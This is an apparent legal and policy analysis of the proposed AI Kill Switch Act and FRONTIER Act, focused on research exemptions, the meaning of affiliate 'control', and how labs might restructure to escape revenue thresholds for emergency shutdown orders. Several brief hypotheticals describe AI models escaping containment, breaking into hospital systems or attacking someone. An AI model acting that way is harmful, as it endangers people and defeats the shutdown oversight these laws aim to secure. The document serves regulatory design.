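The best reason to exempt research is that outside researchers find dangers that developers miss or prefer not to publicise. They need access to powerful models, and a university without a large legal department might abandon a project rather than risk a fine of $2 million a day. After the July breach, the magazine Reason quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety "will be solved in the open, collaboratively". His company's business depends on shared models, but it had also just been attacked, and its researchers had good reason to want strong models for defence.

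The argument against an exemption is that a model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous if nobody paid for it. A university may also have weaker security than a large company, and more people coming and going. Federal rules on dangerous germs and toxins reflect this by requiring universities, like companies, to register to hold anthrax. The AI Kill Switch Act also protects researchers by excluding structured testing from its list of covered incidents. Even without the exemption, an academic who provoked bad behaviour in a properly isolated model would not give the Secretary grounds for an order.

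Nuclear law offers a good compromise. The Atomic Energy Act directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate research reactors only as much as safety and security require, so that varied research can continue. The commission can still order a university to shut its reactor down. Congress could similarly exempt research from the duty to build and document special shutdown controls, but let the Secretary issue an emergency order if a university's model escaped.

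The order should disrupt research as little as possible. A university could often keep studying a dangerous model on computers with no outside connection, and its findings might help others running similar models. The FRONTIER Act already allows an order of this kind, but a professor who could go to prison for breaking it would need to know exactly which experiments could continue.

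## Avoiding the thresholds through corporate restructuring

A company that earned $900 million a year from one AI system could try to escape the AI Kill Switch Act by dividing into two companies that earned $450 million each. The Act prevents this by adding up the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), and the FRONTIER Act and the state laws have similar rules. These rules work well against a company that splits into subsidiaries, but less well when a company hands part of its business to outsiders.

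### Affiliates and control

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act defines two companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. If a parent has two subsidiaries that each earn $300 million from the same system, the Act treats each of the three companies as earning $600 million from it.

Only revenue is added up in this way. Each company must still meet the Act's other two conditions on its own, by operating the technology and offering it to third parties. A developer could therefore have one subsidiary run the model and another sell access to it. The Act would probably cover the seller, because its website is a system that incorporates the model, but the seller could cut off only its own customers. The subsidiary running the model could argue that the Act does not cover it, because it serves only its sister company, which is not a third party. A court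 might well find that it serves the public through its sister, but Congress could remove the doubt by counting affiliates together for these conditions too.

A bigger problem is that the bill does not define "control". Other federal rules define it in very different ways:

- Merger notification rules generally require half of a corporation's votes, or a contractual right to name half of its directors.
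- Banking law requires only 25% of a class of voting shares, and regulators can find control below that if an investor has a "controlling influence" over management.
- Securities rules ask who has the power to direct a company's management and policies, including "by contract".

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after a restructuring in October 2025. A voting stake of that size would make two companies affiliates under the banking test, but not by itself under the merger test. OpenAI is so far above the threshold that the choice of test hardly matters to it, but a smaller developer with one large investor might not know whether the Act covered it.

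The FRONTIER Act also leaves "control" undefined. In the text on Trahan's website, every kind of affiliate in the Act's definition involves control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a company's direct subsidiaries. For example, Alphabet owns XXVI Holdings, which owns Google. On the literal reading, Google is an affiliate of Alphabet but not of XXVI Holdings.

This is almost certainly a drafting error. New York's rule, in the New York State Assembly (2026) bill A. 9449, covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", and the House drafters seem to have kept only the end of a similar phrase. Judges sometimes correct such errors. In *Green v. Bock Laundry* (1989), the Supreme Court read "defendant" in a rule of evidence as "criminal defendant", because the literal meaning produced a result Congress could hardly have wanted.

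The slip would matter most for the Act's financial tiers, since a developer could argue that a direct subsidiary's revenue did not count towards the $5 billion that makes it "very large". It would matter less for emergency orders, which also bind anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the developer. But breaking an order can lead to prison, and judges tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Congress could fix the definition by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

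### One model and three operators

Suppose a lab stops selling access to its model and licenses the weights to three unrelated companies, which run copies on their own machines. Each operator earns $400 million a year from customers and pays the lab $150 million. Customers now spend $1.2 billion a year on the model, but the AI Kill Switch Act, read literally, covers neither the lab nor the operators. Each operator has no affiliates and earns less than the $500 million threshold, and the lab earns $450 million from the licenses.

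If the lab raised its fee to $170 million, it would earn $510 million from the three companies but might still be outside the Act. Its better argument would be that it does not meet the condition of offering the model through a hosted service or something similar, because sending the companies a file of weights, like publishing the weights, probably does not count. It could also claim that it no longer operates the model, but that claim would fail if its own researchers still ran a copy, because operating the technology counts under the Act even when it is not done for customers.

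The Secretary of Homeland Security could respond that the lab controls the operators by contract. A licence might let the lab set prices, approve customers, cut off operators that broke the rules and decide when operators must install a new version. If the lab had enough of these rights, a court applying the securities test could find control. The operators would then be affiliates, and the Act would count the full $1.2 billion.

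Under this reading, a lab's right to make operators stop the model in an emergency would be evidence of control. A lab that wanted to stay outside the Act would then have a reason to give up this right, which a responsible lab should want. Congress could remove this incentive by providing that safety terms in a licence do not count towards control.

The FRONTIER Act covers the same arrangement much better. The lab remains a frontier developer because it trained the model, regardless of what it earns or who runs the copies. Licensing the weights also counts as deployment, so the Secretary of Commerce could order the lab to suspend the licences. Operators who knew of the order and kept running the model under their licences would probably be acting in concert with the lab, so the order would bind them too.

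Under New York's law, the lab would be a frontier developer but not a "large" one, assuming it had no other revenue. The operators would have no duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

### Other structures

| Structure | AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
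| Spin-off to the lab's shareholders | May not apply for the first year; then depends on who controls both companies | Possible if the company that trained the model still runs it |
| Operator in which the lab has a minority stake and contract rights | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Possible, through the lab |
| Licences to independent operators | May cover nobody | Possible, through the lab |
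| Outright sale of the weights | May cover nobody until the next January | Doubtful if the sale came first |
| Foreign operator | Covered on paper if it meets the tests | Possible on paper if the lab controls it |
| Nonprofit shell | Probably covered if it serves the lab's business | Possible |

**A sale of the weights** could leave a model temporarily uncovered because the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test uses the preceding calendar year. If a lab earned $2 billion from a model last year and sold it outright in February, the lab would no longer operate the model or offer it to anyone. The buyer would do both, but because it earned nothing from the model last year, it would not become a covered entity until the following January at the earliest, unless another system already made it one. For the rest of the year, the Act might not require anyone to be able to shut down the model. Buying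 the company that owns the model would not have this effect, because that company's revenue history would come with it.

The bill also doesn't specify what happens if a company sells a model after receiving an order. A court might still enforce the order against the buyer. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the Supreme Court let the federal labour board hold a buyer responsible for the previous owner's violation because the buyer had known about it. But that decision relied partly on the policies of labour law, so writing the rule into the statute would be safer. The FRONTIER Act does this by binding the developer's "successors and assigns".

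The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply when a developer sells its model before Commerce issues an order. Commerce can restrict only a frontier developer's activities, and a buyer that has never trained a large model may not be a frontier developer. The seller still is one, but it has stopped using the model. Commerce could address the order to the seller and argue that the buyer is bound as an "assign", since the clause does not distinguish between sales before and after an order. The buyer would reply that the seller had nothing left to suspend. Commerce would do better to act before the sale closed, because making a model available to a third party counts as deployment. But it might not learn of the sale in time, because a large developer need not update its disclosure statement until the day of the transfer, and a smaller one need not file a statement at all. Congress could cover these buyers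 by treating anyone who acquires and runs a frontier model as a frontier developer.

**A spin-off** gives a lab's shareholders direct ownership of a new company. It creates the same first-year gap under the AI Kill Switch Act if the new company has no earlier revenue from the technology. After that, the result depends on whether any shareholder controls both companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so if Meta gave its AI business to its shareholders with the same voting rights, he would control both companies and their revenue would be combined under the Act. If thousands of investors owned both companies and none had a controlling stake, the companies would probably not be affiliates, even though they had the same owners.

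The difficulty with foreign operators lies more in enforcing the law than in defining whom it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test has no geographical limit, and courts would probably apply the Act to a foreign company that served American customers. If that company were a subsidiary of an American lab, a judge could also pressure the parent. Enforcing the Act against a truly independent operator abroad would be as hard as enforcing it against any other foreign company.

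A lab might try to use the noncommercial exemption through **a nonprofit shell**. It would give its model to a charity that ran it "for research" and provided answers to the lab's commercial subsidiary. This would probably fail because the charity would be making the model available for commercial use.

### Evidence from other thresholds

Companies change their behaviour to stay below legal thresholds, even when the savings are fairly small. In France, many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found more than twice as many with 49 employees as with 50. They compared the observed sizes with a model of how large the firms would have been without the rules, and estimated that the rules' cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Later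 work by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu suggests that some of these firms under-reported their employee numbers rather than staying small.

The threshold in American merger law is closer to those in the AI bills because it depends on a dollar value that companies can influence. Buyers must notify the government before most deals above a certain size. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40% more deals just below the threshold than they would expect from the overall pattern of deal sizes. These deals also tended to have contract terms that left more room to assign a low value. An AI company that divides a subscription fee among several models has similar room.

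Evidence also suggests that companies split up to stay below thresholds. When Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989, it offered a favourable method of calculating the tax to corporations with no more than ¥500 million in annual sales. Onji (2009), in *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds*, compared the sizes of corporations before and after the change and found a new cluster just below the limit. He attributes this to larger firms turning parts of their business into separate corporations. An affiliate rule would stop most of these splits, since the same owners generally kept control.

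Large, well-advised companies also restructure when enough money is at stake. In 2010, Congress ended an exemption that had freed foreign banks' US holding companies from American capital requirements. Barclays restructured that year so that its main US company was no longer a bank holding company, and Deutsche Bank did the same in 2012. Both kept their American businesses. The Federal Reserve responded in 2014 with a rule requiring the largest foreign banks to place their US subsidiaries under a single American holding company that had to meet the capital requirements.

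### Whether AI developers would do the same

Frontier labs may not split themselves up, mainly because they would gain too little. A French firm gives up little by staying at 49 employees, and a Japanese owner who creates a second corporation still controls both. The lab with three operators, however, has to give money and influence to companies it does not control.

Suppose each of the three operators spends $150 million a year to run the model and has $100 million left after also paying the lab's fee. The lab could have earned that combined $300 million itself by serving the same customers at the same cost. Maintaining the required shutdown controls should cost much less, since even a team of 100 engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million.

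The lab might also want to protect itself against an emergency order. An order that shut the model down for 90 days would cost about $296 million in sales, roughly what the licences cost the lab every year. As protection against such orders, the licences would therefore be worth their cost only if the lab expected an order almost every year. The lab would also have to trust three companies to protect weights that a rival or a foreign government might want to steal.

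Splitting up a business to avoid building a shutdown control would make even less sense for the largest developers. If all of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, came from one system, it would have to divide the business among at least 95 unrelated companies to keep each below $500 million.

The argument is much weaker for a lab near the threshold. A lab that earned $510 million could get below it by letting an unrelated reseller take over a few large customers, which might cost very little. The argument is also weaker for a lab that expects an order within weeks, perhaps because its model has just attacked somebody, since that lab might be glad to sell the model quickly. Deutsche Bank's example suggests that even a very large company will restructure if the alternative costs billions.

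A company can also fall outside the Act unintentionally. Amazon and Google already sell access to Anthropic's models, so a developer could easily end up with several independent operators for ordinary business reasons. Unintentional exemption is probably more likely than deliberate avoidance, and just as bad for safety.

Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo, who wrote the definitions section of the comments by Weil and colleagues, warn that easily circumvented thresholds "risk becoming useless once a few actors demonstrate the ease of circumvention". They consider thresholds based on training compute hard to circumvent and prefer them to thresholds based on the developer. Corporate restructuring supports their view, because moving a model between companies does not change how many operations were used to train it. This makes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power harder to avoid through restructuring,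 though the power still depends on who trained the model.

### Clauses against avoidance

Neither House bill has a general rule against restructuring to avoid coverage. Four existing or proposed clauses could serve as models.

| Clause | Central wording | Would it apply to the three-operator licence? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 and early versions of New York's RAISE Act | Courts "shall disregard corporate formalities" if affiliates set out to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" | No; the operators are not affiliates |
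| Transfer clause in earlier versions of the RAISE Act | A buyer of "full intellectual property rights" becomes the large developer if the seller "retains none" | No; the lab keeps its rights |
| Article 13 of the EU Digital Markets Act | A company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent the thresholds | Possibly, if the aim was avoidance |
| US merger rule, 16 CFR 801.90 | Officials disregard a device for avoidance and apply the law "to the substance of the transaction" | Possibly, if the aim was avoidance |

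The clause on corporate formalities is meant for a company that uses an empty shell company to avoid liability. A court must also find that the corporate structure would frustrate an injunction or the recovery of penalties or damages. It can then make all the affiliates jointly liable, so that a parent company has to pay what its subsidiary cannot. This would help against a foreign or nonprofit shell that a lab controlled. But the clause applies only after a violation, and it does not extend the law to anyone below a threshold.

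The New York State Assembly's original RAISE bill, A. 6453, used almost the same words as SB 1047 and added the transfer clause. The New York State Senate's amended version, S. 6953-A, kept both. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* shows that the clause was still in the version that went to the governor, and discusses it together with the exemption for universities. The two are related because, without the clause, a university could train a model under the exemption and sell it to a company that had never trained one, and possibly neither would be a large developer.

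The 2026 text, which takes effect in January, drops both clauses, but New York kept some weaker protections. A large developer must file a new disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, and a privately held one must list everybody who owns at least 5% of it. The definition of a "person" still includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If a lab and its three operators had agreed on the licences in order to stay below $500 million, the state could argue that they were one person with $1.2 billion in revenue, though ordinary licences probably would not be enough to support that argument.

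Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act would be a better model for the AI Kill Switch Act. The Digital Markets Act regulates the largest online platforms, partly on the basis of their turnover and number of users. Article 13 forbids companies from splitting up services to avoid these thresholds by "contractual, commercial, technical or any other means", which could include a licence. If the European Commission suspects a company of doing this, it can demand information, and it can still designate the company for regulation as if it had not split.

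The US merger rule is broader, and the government has used it. In 2016, Toshiba wanted to sell its medical equipment business to Canon and get the money before its financial year ended, without waiting for antitrust clearance. Canon paid about $6.1 billion, mostly for an option to buy the business's voting shares later. A newly created company bought those shares for about $900 and held them in the meantime. In 2019, the Justice Department alleged that this was a device for avoidance under the rule, and the two companies settled for $2.5 million each. The rule covered the scheme, but a combined penalty of less than 0.1% of the price would not deter many others.

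The merger rule is a regulation, which suggests that Homeland Security could adopt a similar rule without waiting for Congress. A clause against sham structures would fit well in the Secretary's yearly update of the definition of a covered entity, and the update could also specify which kinds of control count. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce no similar power to redefine "developer" or "affiliate".

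Article 13 and the merger rule both depend on the company's purpose. A lab could defend its licences by arguing, perhaps truthfully, that the operators had more computing power or better access to foreign customers. The three operators would then remain outside the AI Kill Switch Act, although their customers would be just as exposed to a fault in the model.

Congress could avoid the question of purpose by counting what customers pay for the technology, whoever receives the money. The three operators' revenues would then be added together, for a total of $1.2 billion, and each operator would have to be able to shut down its own copy. Revenue from before a sale or spin-off would also count, so a new owner would be covered from the first day. An operator might not know how much its competitors earn from the same model, so the lab would have to tell its licensees when the total passed $500 million.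 The lab could require sales reports as a condition of the licence, as companies that charge royalties often do.
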